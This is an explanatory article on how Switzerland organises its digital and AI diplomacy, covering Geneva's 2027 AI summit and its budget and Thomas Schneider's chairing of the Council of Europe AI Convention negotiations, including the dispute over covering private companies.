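# Switzerland's digital diplomacy and Thomas Schneider's role in the Council of Europe AI treaty

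## Who speaks for Switzerland on digital and AI policy abroad?

Two government departments handle most of Switzerland's diplomacy on the internet, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, and several ambassadors work on it rather than a single "tech ambassador". Thomas Schneider, who chaired the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, is an ambassador but works for the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German), not the foreign ministry. He gave his statement at the AI summit in India, *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026), as the office's Vice-Director and Co-Director of International Relations.

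The Swiss government, the Federal Council, consists of seven ministers who decide collectively and each head a department. Ignazio Cassis heads the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA). Albert Rösti heads the department for environment, transport, energy and communications (DETEC), which includes OFCOM. The government's *Federal Councillor Albert Rösti to open AI for Good Global Summit* (2026) announced that Rösti would give the opening speech at that July's AI conference in Geneva.

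"International Geneva" is shorthand for the UN bodies, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and NGOs in the city. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg with 46 member states, including Switzerland. It is separate from the European Union, which Switzerland has not joined.

The word "ambassador" causes some of the confusion. In Switzerland, the title can come with a post at home, including one outside the foreign ministry. The FDFA's press release *New Swiss ambassadors* (26 November 2025) announces the title for the head of international affairs at the food safety and veterinary office and for the head of the tax division in the finance department's secretariat for international finance. An ambassador at the communications office fits the same practice.

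### The Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021–24

The foreign ministry's digital work originated in parliament. In September 2017 Claude Béglé, then a member of the National Council (the lower house), submitted a postulate, a request that the government examine a question and report back. He asked how Switzerland could become the world's centre for governing cyberspace. He also proposed a kind of Geneva Convention for digitalisation, which a neutral organisation in Geneva would carry out. The Federal Council was willing to write a report but had reservations about the convention. It thought that most of the parties concerned would distrust the convention and that it would be hard to implement. The National Council adopted the postulate in March 2018 by 113 votes to 78.

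The answer was the Swiss Federal Council's *Digital Foreign Policy Strategy 2021-24* (2020), which the government approved on 4 November 2020. It followed from the broader Foreign Policy Strategy 2020–23, in which digitalisation had for the first time been one of four thematic priorities. The strategy has four fields of action:

- **Digital governance**, meaning the rules and institutions for the digital space. Geneva's role belongs here, as does help for developing countries that lack the expertise to apply such rules.
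- **Prosperity and sustainable development**, which runs from the World Trade Organization's talks on digital trade to financial technology and the use of data in aid projects.
- **Cybersecurity**, including cooperation to lower the risk of cyberattacks between states.
- **Digital self-determination**, the idea that people should control their data and decide who has access to it.

The Federal Council was cautious about regulation, preferring to apply existing international law to the digital space wherever possible and to support new rules only where there was a gap. It thought rules should cover the conduct of governments and companies, not the technology. It remained sceptical of a single binding instrument for everything digital, partly because Western governments feared that a new treaty would weaken the principle that existing international law applies in full online.

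AI posed a different problem because so many texts already existed. The strategy cites a UN count of roughly 160 sets of AI ethics policies in 2020, and the Federal Council worried that governments and companies would pick whichever forum suited them. A Swiss official later chaired talks on a binding AI treaty, which fits slightly awkwardly with that worry. But the strategy left room for new rules where existing ones fell short, and a treaty on AI and human rights is much narrower than Béglé's convention.

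The Federal Council wrote that carrying out the strategy would require action by every department, not only the FDFA, and more cooperation between them. The FDFA was to coordinate, represent Swiss interests coherently and build up Geneva. The Federal Council hoped to attract the institutions of any future digital governance to the city and to strengthen those already there, such as the secretariat of the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

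### Three posts in the foreign ministry

By the middle of 2021 the FDFA had three senior people whose titles sounded much alike.

Jon Fanzun was special envoy for cyber foreign and security policy by May 2021, when he spoke at a large cybersecurity conference. The RSA Conference's *Jon Fanzun* describes his office as responsible for both the strategy and the daily running of Swiss policy in this area. He had been the FDFA's chief of staff from 2012 to 2018. The strategy of 2020 helps to explain why "cyber" had its own envoy. In international usage, the word mostly refers to security and confidence-building between states, while "digital" also covers the economy, society and politics.

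Alexandre Fasel became Switzerland's first special representative for science diplomacy in June 2021, after serving as ambassador in London. Science diplomacy includes using scientific evidence in foreign policy, helping scientists cooperate across borders, and using that cooperation to build trust where official channels are weak. According to the FDFA's *Federal Council appoints special representative for science diplomacy* (February 2021), Fasel was to bring together scientists, companies, governments and civil society to strengthen Geneva as a place for digital governance. He knew the city's institutions because he had led the Swiss mission to the UN there from 2013 to 2016. According to the FDFA's *Alexandre Fasel*, he has been State Secretary since 1 September 2023, in charge of the State Secretariat, which contains the ministry's policy divisions.

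Benedikt Wechsler took over the new Digitalisation Division in July 2021 and was responsible for implementing the strategy. His deputy was Katharina Frey, a diplomat with a law degree. Metaverse Safety Week's *Katharina Frey* describes her as "establishing" the division within the ministry.

Wechsler worked in journalism before he joined the FDFA in 1996. He advised Swiss presidents on diplomacy in five separate years or terms and was the foreign minister's chief of staff from 2008 to 2012, just before Fanzun became chief of staff of the department. From 2016 to 2019 he ran the embassy in Denmark, which experimented with "open" and "pop-up" embassies and won a Danish design prize for it. He then spent two years as consul general in San Francisco, where he represented Switzerland in 13 American states and worked on what diplomats call tech diplomacy, which means dealing with technology companies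 and researchers as well as governments. Singapore International Cyber Week's *Ambassador Benedikt Wechsler* credits him with "pioneering" this work in Silicon Valley. Speaker biographies tend to flatter, but his postings suggest that he preferred to take diplomacy out of the embassy and to the people building the technology.

The division's remit was similar in some ways. According to the FDFA's website in March 2024, the division had overall responsibility for the 2021–24 strategy and for coordinating with everyone else involved. It led an expert group on digital foreign policy to make sure the strategy was carried out, and it held digital and cyber dialogues with partner states. It was supposed to become the ministry's centre of expertise for relations with the private sector, for example through the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace, and to set up a network of "Digital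 Knots" among Swiss embassies and consulates. It was also meant to strengthen Geneva under the heading "digital host state", the policy of offering the city's organisations a secure digital base and a place to negotiate technology rules. Its task on AI, to make a Swiss contribution to "innovative solutions" in governance, was fairly open-ended.

### From division to section

By 24 September 2025, the FDFA had replaced its Digitalisation Division with a Digital and New Tech Policy Section inside the Prosperity and Sustainability Division. The ministry described this as a transitional phase, so even the section's name may be provisional. Its announcement did not include the date of the change or the name of a section head.

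The official reason is that digital expertise belongs in a broader thematic structure, where the ministry can "exploit synergies more effectively" and treat digitalisation as a cross-cutting subject. There is a reasonable case for this, because data rules affect trade, AI affects health and energy, and the Prosperity and Sustainability Division exists to connect such subjects with foreign policy. Swissinfo's *Meet the woman in charge of Swiss prosperity* gives the example of a pandemic, in which the division's job is to prevent Swiss diplomats abroad from suggesting one approach while the health ministry takes another.

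The change also put digital policy one level lower in the organisation chart. The 2024 menu on the FDFA's *Prosperity and Sustainability Division* page lists the two divisions side by side under the State Secretariat. Digital policy now sits within a division that, according to the FDFA's *State Secretariat* (2026), also handles finance, corruption, climate, biodiversity, outer space, the Arctic and Switzerland's maritime strategy.

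A similar change had already appeared in the strategy papers. Digitalisation was a separate priority for 2020–23, but the Foreign Policy Strategy 2024–27 lists it as objective 27, under the priority of democracy and governance.

It is harder to judge how much the work itself shrank, because neither the FDFA's old list nor its new one includes staff numbers or a budget, which would be a better measure than wording. The section kept Geneva, trustworthy data spaces and AI rules. It also has three measures from the National Cyberstrategy: strengthening digital Geneva, developing international rules for cyberspace, and cooperating with partner countries and centres of expertise. The new list leaves out the expert group, the "Digital Knots" and the private-sector centre. Its language is also weaker in places. The old division bore "overall responsibility" for a strategy, while the new section "is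 involved in" processes to develop AI regulation. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the division's strategy ran only to 2024.

Alexandra Baumann headed the Prosperity and Sustainability Division when the digital section joined it. She had taken over from Stefan Estermann in 2022, as Polarjournal's *New ambassador represents Swiss Arctic policy* (2022) reported, after three years as diplomatic adviser to the finance minister and earlier postings in Berlin and at the UN in New York. The Point Zero Forum's *Alexandra Baumann*, written for a June 2026 financial technology conference, describes her as the ministry's focal point for AI and new technologies and the incoming ambassador to Singapore. She presented her credentials there that summer, according to *Presentation of Credentials Ceremony, 12 August 2026* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

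Her successor is Balz Abplanalp. The FDFA's *New Swiss ambassadors* (2025), released on 15 October, gives him the title of ambassador in his new role as head of the division. Wechsler is on neither that list nor the one of 26 November, so the lists do not show where he went after the division closed. Some conference pages still present Wechsler as "Head of Digitalization" and Baumann as a division head in Bern.

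### The division of labour in December 2026

Because of this split, several offices are involved in the AI treaty. Within the FDFA, the Eurasia Division looks after Swiss interests in the Council of Europe, and it also covers the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. In October 2025, the government chose Pascale Baeriswyl to succeed the retiring Claude Wild as its permanent representative in Strasbourg, Swissinfo reported. The AI policy expertise that Schneider brought to the negotiations is based in OFCOM, which is under a different minister.

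The FDFA's International Security Division handles cyber rules between states alongside arms control, although the digital section also lists those rules among its tasks. Digital trade belongs to the economics department, whose State Secretariat for Economic Affairs has a unit for services and digital trade (SECO, 2026). Thomas Gürber, previously Deputy State Secretary in Bern, has headed the Swiss mission to the UN in Geneva since April 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Presentation of Credentials* (2026).

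The departments do work together. On 1 April 2026, Schneider moderated a roundtable in Zurich with FDFA ambassador Markus Reubi and ICT4Peace Foundation founder Daniel Stauffacher on the AI summit that Geneva will host in 2027. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) collects the results. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* identifies Reubi as the foreign ministry's project lead for the summit. DETEC leads the preparations in cooperation with the FDFA and the economics department, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In August the government added Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the Federal Council's delegate to coordinate them.

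| Subject | Office | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy overall | FDFA | Ignazio Cassis, minister; Alexandre Fasel, State Secretary |
| Tech diplomacy, digital Geneva, access to AI | FDFA, Prosperity and Sustainability Division | Balz Abplanalp, division head (appointment announced October 2025) |
| International affairs of the communications office, including AI governance | OFCOM, in DETEC | Thomas Schneider, under Albert Rösti as minister |
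| Security rules for cyberspace | FDFA, International Security Division, with the digital section | |
| Relations with the Council of Europe | FDFA, Eurasia Division and the mission in Strasbourg | Pascale Baeriswyl, permanent representative (appointment announced October 2025) |
| UN and other organisations in Geneva | FDFA, Swiss mission in Geneva | Thomas Gürber |
| Digital trade | SECO, in the economics department | |
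| Geneva AI Summit 2027 | DETEC, with the FDFA and the economics department | Fabiola Gianotti, Federal Council delegate; Markus Reubi, FDFA project lead |

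## What does Switzerland do with Geneva as a centre for technology governance?

Switzerland is too small to write the world's rules on AI or the internet, so it tries to be the place where other countries discuss them. The UN agencies and other organisations already in Geneva give it an advantage. Like most host states, Switzerland grants them immunities and tax exemptions, and a joint foundation of the federal government and the canton of Geneva gives them interest-free loans for buildings. The digital host state policy builds on these older benefits.

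### Geneva's technology bodies and their competitors

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecommunications standards, has its headquarters in Geneva. Since 2017 it has organised AI for Good, a yearly conference that attracts more than 5,000 people and that Switzerland has supported as a co-host. These details come from UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of draft papers to the Federal Council that became public under freedom of information law. (UVEK and EDA are the German abbreviations for DETEC and the FDFA.)

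AI for Good matters to the Swiss partly because it brings ministers, engineers and companies to Geneva, and other organisers can hold events for them the same week. In July 2026 it coincided with international talks on governing AI, as Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) reported. These talks were the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments compare approaches but cannot adopt binding rules. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

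Rösti spoke there on 6 July for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that promotes human rights on the internet and that Switzerland chaired in 2026. He wanted AI governance to be based on human rights, and he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. He also told the UN to set an example in its own practices. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports his main procedural demand, that companies, researchers and civil society groups should take part alongside governments. The principle suits Geneva, where many such groups already have offices.

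Switzerland also pays for its role as host. At AI for Good in July 2025, a deputy state secretary announced that the Federal Council had approved CHF 269 million to strengthen International Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). That money is for multilateral cooperation in general, so it does not show how much Switzerland spends on technology governance.

UVEK and EDA warned the Federal Council in 2025 that UN headquarters wanted to move important parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. Governments in the Gulf and in Europe were also courting international organisations for their own cities, and American policy was shrinking the UN's offices around the world. In one example of the competition with New York, the UN General Assembly gave Geneva the first meeting of the Global Dialogue but scheduled the second for New York in 2027.

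### The Geneva Dialogue, the Swiss Call and ICAIN

Besides hosting other people's meetings, the foreign ministry has started its own initiatives. The oldest of the three best known is the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace, which began in 2018. DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats, runs it. Technology companies, researchers, security specialists and civil society groups take part.

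UN member states have agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, but private companies write and repair most of the software involved. Participants in the Dialogue therefore work out what the norms should mean for companies and other non-state groups. Their main product is the Geneva Manual, which offers voluntary guidance and was first published in December 2023. It began with the norms on secure supply chains and on reporting software vulnerabilities.

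The ministry started the Swiss Call for Trust and Transparency in AI with ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. The initiative brings AI companies, researchers and diplomats together to discuss what developers can do about risks without waiting for legislation. Its results are therefore harder to identify than those of the Geneva Dialogue, which has produced a manual.

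The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is meant to let researchers who have a useful project but no supercomputer, many of them in poorer countries, use its partners' machines and expertise. The ministry presented it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Its founding partners included ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, the Finnish-hosted supercomputer consortium LUMI and the network Data Science Africa.

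It is uncertain how much weight the government still gives the three initiatives now that the Digitalisation Division is gone. When UVEK and EDA listed possible partners in Geneva for the AI summit, they named the ITU, the World Economic Forum and the science foundation GESDA, but none of the three. The omission hints at the government's priorities but does not prove that any of the initiatives has stopped. Rösti did tell the Global Dialogue that participation by developing countries, which is ICAIN's subject, would be one of Switzerland's main concerns in 2027.

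### How Geneva got the 2027 AI summit

The biggest Swiss project in this field is the Geneva AI Summit of 21 and 22 June 2027. It will be the fifth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Rösti proposed Geneva as a venue during the Paris summit in February 2025. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* reported that he was then considering 2026, but India hosted that year's summit.

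On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council expressed its intention to host the 2027 global AI summit. It made DETEC and the FDFA jointly responsible and assumed no additional cost to the federal budget (*Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). The public aims were to shape the debate on AI governance and to promote Switzerland as a place for research. The internal case was similar but included more about the threats to Geneva. The two departments also hoped that the summit would push small and medium-sized Swiss companies to use AI more.

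The summit series has no formal procedure for choosing a host, but in practice the current host has a say in who comes next. By December 2025 India had sent what UVEK and EDA called certain positive signals but had made no official promise, and other countries were also interested. The two departments responded by setting aside CHF 130,000 for a small campaign to host the summit, including CHF 50,000 for a stand at the New Delhi summit and CHF 20,000 for an event in Davos. Switzerland also co-chaired one of India's preparatory working groups, and the Swiss president was to lead the delegation to New Delhi.

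On 28 January 2026 the government confirmed its intention to host the 2027 AI summit and announced that it had secured the funding. The final decision was still due at the meeting in New Delhi, according to the Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). By then DETEC had taken the lead. President Guy Parmelin announced Geneva as the venue on 19 February, at a session with the Indian prime minister and the Brazilian president, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

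### Schneider's keynote in New Delhi

Schneider said the next day that Switzerland would "only be the facilitators" of the summit. The Swiss had not yet chosen a focus and wanted to hear from others first. They would look for areas where countries already shared a goal, then work on practical steps towards it. He did not want to duplicate existing forums such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum, AI for Good and the OECD. The DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform would help countries with fewer resources work out which of these forums mattered to them.

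The most substantial part of Schneider's keynote compared AI with engines. Engines automated physical labour much as AI automates cognitive labour, he argued, and no single institution or treaty governs engines. Instead, societies have built up thousands of technical, legal and social norms over 200 years. These cover the engines, the machines around them, the people who operate them, the infrastructure, and the rights of anyone harmed. Rules for aircraft are more uniform internationally than rules for cars, which people mostly use locally. He expected AI governance to develop in the same way, with the AI Convention as one instrument among many.

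*Geneva as a stage*, an interview with Schneider by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), introduces the summit in more ambitious terms, saying that Switzerland wants to mediate fairly between the major power blocs and also present its own approach to regulation as a middle way. A host can do both, but promoting its own model would go beyond facilitating and give countries with a different one some reason to doubt that Switzerland is only there to help.

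### The plan and the budget

By August 2026 the summit had a theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. These are broad enough to cover almost any proposal. The departments had a practical reason for this breadth, having argued in December that themes chosen so early could be out of date within months. By then they had already received more than 80 suggestions from federal offices and from outside groups, which submitted theirs through OFCOM's Plateforme Tripartite, a forum open to anyone interested.

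In addition to coordination, the Swiss Federal Council wants Fabiola Gianotti, as Delegate, to shape the summit's strategic position, recruit prominent participants and encourage initiatives that could last beyond it. She headed CERN from 2016 to 2025, the first person to serve two full terms, and has lived in Geneva for more than twenty years. Her experience of running a laboratory that depends on many governments should help her in the job.

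The summit will take place at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. In the preceding months, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can discuss its themes at a series of events called "Road to Geneva", and organisers can announce their own events on the summit's website, according to OFCOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government also has a report that draws on the April roundtable in Zurich and on written submissions from an open call, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

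The main event will cost about CHF 6 million, on the government's August estimate. That is cheap for this series: UVEK and EDA put Britain's spending at about CHF 43 million and France's at €13 million, without security. They gave several reasons for the difference:

- **Ministers instead of heads of government.** Presidents and prime ministers would add several million francs for security and protocol. The departments expected them to attract more attention, but thought the gain would be smaller for Switzerland than for a large country with a powerful president.
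- **Existing facilities.** Geneva already has the conference centres, and foreign diplomatic missions can look after their own ministers.
- **AI for Good.** The departments planned the summit around the ITU's conference, which they expected from 21 to 25 June, so that it could provide much of the surrounding programme.

The draft budget of December 2025 came to CHF 4.9 million before a 10% reserve. Palexpo accounted for CHF 1 million and security for CHF 600,000, a third of it for cybersecurity. Lunches and coffee for about 2,200 people would cost CHF 375,000, more than the CHF 250,000 for translation. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Rösti was confident in September that the summit would succeed despite its fairly small budget. The budget would still be stretched if heads of government decided to come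 after all, because the draft did not cover their security.

Sponsors and other outside partners are paying for a large part of it. DETEC offered CHF 2 million and the FDFA about CHF 1.4 million in staff and services, which left a gap of about CHF 2 million. By December the departments had promises of CHF 2.5 million, about half of the draft budget, from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society groups, although CHF 750,000 of that was only verbal.

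Under the government's rules, financial contributions may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes, but they do buy access. The core summit is by invitation only, so nobody can buy an ordinary ticket. Under the draft terms in the papers from UVEK and EDA, which may have changed since, a "gold" sponsor that pays at least CHF 250,000 gets a place on a panel in the official programme, six invitations to the core summit and two seats at a VIP dinner. A "light" sponsor gets one invitation for CHF 5,000. Sponsorship doesn't give a company a say over what ministers agree to, but a panel is a good place to influence the discussion, and companies can afford a place on one more easily than most of the industry's critics can.

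### The dispute over a binding treaty

The Swiss government supports international regulation of AI within the leanest possible framework, according to the news report *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (8 July 2026). The government does not see this as choosing innovation over safety. In its address to AI for Good that month, published by the federal environment office (FOEN), it said that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another".

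Many members of parliament wanted more. On 2 October, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Councillors from all parliamentary groups were asking the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit. A few days later, Inside IT reported in *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) that 30 members of both chambers had formed a parliamentary group on AI under Dominik Blunschy.

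Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat from Schaffhausen, made the most far-reaching demand. In the autumn session, she submitted a motion with 14 co-signatories that would instruct the Federal Council to use the summit to start an international process towards a treaty. The treaty would be as ambitious as possible, binding under international law, and would aim to control severe risks from especially capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November but shared part of its aim, as Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported.

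The government has been more receptive to a separate motion with support from all parliamentary groups. Gerhard Andrey, a Green National Councillor and one of its backers, wrote on 25 November that the Federal Council had hesitated at first but now wanted parliament to adopt it. Andrey (2026) writes in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the motion asks for an ambitious summit and matching funding. He wants the summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as well as standards and independent facilities for testing AI models, which he says their makers still largely test themselves. He thinks this cannot wait for a later summit because AI systems are becoming more powerful within weeks and months.

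Some of his proposals would give Swiss institutions new work. The National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could examine AI models much as the Spiez Laboratory examines chemical and biological agents. Countries could negotiate rules for the greatest risks from critical AI systems in Geneva, as they do for large banks in Basel. He also wants a decentralised "CERN for AI", to which Switzerland would contribute its open language model Apertus and its supercomputer Alps.

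De Ventura and Andrey both want the summit to deal with extreme risks, so the government is most likely to object to De Ventura's demand for a binding treaty. That would fit its earlier caution about new treaties and Schneider's view that no single instrument can govern AI. The practical objection is that a call for a binding treaty could drive away governments that Switzerland needs to attend. The summits have produced declarations, and even those can fail to win over the main powers, as when the United States and Britain refused to sign the one in Paris.

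However, De Ventura is asking for less than a treaty by June. She wants Switzerland to start a process, which would not require every major power to agree at once. The comparison with engines does not settle the matter either. Andrey cites nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals, where an accident or a collapse can harm people far beyond one country and where governments created special international rules. Aircraft, Schneider's own example, also have more uniform rules than cars. If the worst risks from AI cross borders as easily, his argument for many different norms is compatible with a binding treaty on those risks.

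The Federal Council's opinion on the motion is only a recommendation, because a motion binds the government once both chambers adopt it. De Ventura's motion could not come to a vote before the winter session of December 2026. The second chamber would normally take it up in a later session, so even if it passed, the government would probably have only a few months to act on it before the summit.

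## How did Thomas Schneider lead the treaty talks, and was he neutral?

Schneider chaired the committee that negotiated the AI Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, from April 2022 to September 2024. The treaty applies in full to public authorities but lets governments choose how to cover private companies, largely because the United States would not accept more. Critics partly blamed Schneider for this. But the drafts he prepared suggest otherwise, and the people who directly accused him of taking the American side did so anonymously.

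### Schneider's background and views

Schneider came to the job from internet governance. From 2014 to 2017, while at OFCOM, he chaired the committee through which governments advise ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. He was also active in EuroDIG, a European forum on internet policy, and in the Council of Europe's committee on media and the information society. Even Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, a critical article from the last weeks of the talks, reported that people in government considered him experienced and willing to listen to civil society.

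In his slides for a talk in Luxembourg, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Schneider argued against a single AI law using the comparison to engines that he later repeated in New Delhi. He wanted governments to ask first what is really new about AI and what existing law doesn't cover, and then to regulate the technology's effects, not the technology itself. He also thought the comparison had limits. AI and data are not physical, so people can copy them and use them anywhere, and AI systems change over time. He therefore thought governments needed faster and more flexible ways of making rules than those inherited from the 19th century.

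This outlook suits a framework convention, which sets general principles and leaves most of the detail to national law or later agreements. Schneider said the treaty was meant to apply existing protections to AI without creating new rights or weakening old ones. Given these views, he was unlikely as chair to push for detailed rules on AI companies, regardless of what Washington wanted.

### From the preparatory committee to Vilnius

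The Council of Europe set up a preparatory committee, CAHAI, in September 2019. In December 2020, CAHAI recommended a new binding treaty over voluntary guidelines or changes to older treaties, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews. A consultation in 2021 found broad support for a treaty but disagreement about whether to regulate companies directly. CAHAI published a list of possible elements for the treaty that December, and its mandate then ended.

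The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over and elected its chair at its first meeting, in Rome in April 2022. On 30 June the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, told the CAI to write a binding treaty quickly. According to EU Monitor, the ministers wanted general principles that were "conducive to innovation" and a treaty that non-member countries could join. The CAI distributed a first text, the "zero draft", the same day.

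All 46 member states had a vote. The Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty (2024) lists 11 observer states, which took part without a vote: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Some accounts give ten because they leave out the Holy See. The European Commission represented the EU, and 68 people from civil society and industry attended as observers.

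The EU slowed the talks at first because it was still writing its own AI Act and did not want the treaty to conflict with it. In August 2022 the Commission told EU governments to stop engaging in the negotiations for the time being, according to a Euractiv report cited in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission received a negotiating mandate in November. Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to spring 2023.

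From then on, a drafting group of "potential Parties", meaning governments and the EU, negotiated the text in private. The group reported to the CAI's plenary, where NGOs, academics and companies could comment and propose amendments.

The CAI agreed on the treaty's text on 14 March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Schneider's time as chair ended that month. He stayed on the committee as vice-chair under Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page.

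### The fight over private companies

By early 2024 the negotiators were considering two models for how the treaty would treat the private sector. Under the opt-out model, the treaty would cover public authorities and companies, but a state could exempt its companies. Swissinfo describes the exemption as temporary, with a review after a few years. Under the opt-in model, the treaty would cover only public authorities unless a state chose to extend it to companies.

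A government could leave companies out under either model, but under opt-out it would have to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. An unnamed insider told Swissinfo that the United States wanted to avoid this embarrassment and was therefore trying to lower the standard for everyone.

The Americans also had a legal reason. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. His negotiators could accept rules for those agencies and for companies working on their behalf, but not for the rest of the private sector. In January 2024, American business groups also urged the Secretary of State to reject binding standards for companies, warning in SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024) against handing US regulatory authority to "an unelected European body".

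Canada, Japan and Britain backed the United States. They argued that human rights conventions traditionally protect people from the state, not from private parties. The Swiss delegation also supported opt-in, which fits the government's general preference for light regulation.

The European Commission and civil society groups wanted opt-out. The Commission argued that AI could threaten people's rights no matter who used it. Opt-out would also have been easy for the EU to comply with, because the AI Act already placed obligations on companies. The Act also made it easier for the EU to give way, since a weak treaty would leave those obligations in place.

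The successive drafts show how the text moved:

- **June 2022:** The zero draft covered only AI systems that the public sector operates, according to Statewatch.
- **January 2023:** Schneider, with the secretariat's support, prepared the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It applied to AI systems whether public or private actors were responsible for them.
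- **July 2023:** A few weeks earlier, the United States had formally proposed opt-in at a plenary. Schneider's next text, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), still made no distinction between public and private actors.
- **December 2023:** The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published after the second reading had three options. One covered everyone equally. Another applied the treaty to public authorities and asked states to take "appropriate steps" on companies. A third covered everyone in principle but let states deal with companies progressively.

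The dispute lasted until the final week in March 2024, when the United States and its three allies were still trying to exempt companies from the treaty, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

### What governments agreed to

Under Article 3 of the final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), each state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other private actors, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it will do.

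Hoxtell is broadly right to consider this a victory for opt-in. The text does go further than the American proposal of 2023, under which a state that declared nothing would have had no duty concerning companies. But the duty is fairly easy to meet. According to the explanatory report, it is binding but does not necessarily require new laws, and voluntary measures can count. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

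The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. Its officials argued that a state with a poor human rights record, such as China, should not be able to join while exempting its security services, and that democracies should not exempt theirs either. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The EU position prevailed, so a state does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although these activities must still comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions.

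The treaty does not cover national defence. It covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. It mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Where the treaty does apply, it has seven general principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The EU's official journal has published the full text in German as the Council of Europe's *Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über künstliche Intelligenz und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*. Beyond the principles, it has two main sets of duties:

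- **Remedies.** States must make sure that there is documentation on AI systems that can significantly affect human rights. Where appropriate, the people affected should receive enough of it to challenge a decision, and they must be able to complain to an authority.
- **Risk and impact assessment.** States must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life. These include documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use.

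Some of these duties became weaker during the talks. Schneider's draft of July 2023 gave people a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system and, in some cases, the option of dealing with a human instead. In the final text, states only "seek to ensure" that people know, and the option of a human is gone. The July draft also required states to create mechanisms for banning or suspending uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, whereas the final version has them assess whether a ban is needed. Both changes weakened the treaty even for governments' own use of AI, which nobody disputed it should cover.

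To see how the compromise on companies works in practice, suppose a city and a supermarket chain use the same software to rank job applicants, and the software unfairly gives women lower scores.

The city is a public authority, so the treaty applies in full. The state must have measures to prevent the software from discriminating and must ensure that someone assesses its risks. A rejected applicant should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have somewhere to complain. These requirements also apply if the city pays a recruitment firm to run the software.

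At the supermarket, the applicant's protection depends on the state's declaration. If the state applies the treaty's obligations to companies, she has much the same protection. If it chooses other measures, it might rely on its existing discrimination law and voluntary guidance for employers. She could still sue under that law, but the treaty would not guarantee her the information she needs to show how the software treated her. In both cases the treaty binds the state, not the employer, so her rights come from national law.

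### Did Schneider favour the United States?

The best-documented complaint is about the closed drafting group, which excluded NGOs and companies and whose documents were confidential. Observers did see drafts, but Hoxtell found that they had little time to comment and often had to repeat their points in the plenary to make sure governments had noticed them. Observers still won some changes, including language on impact assessments.

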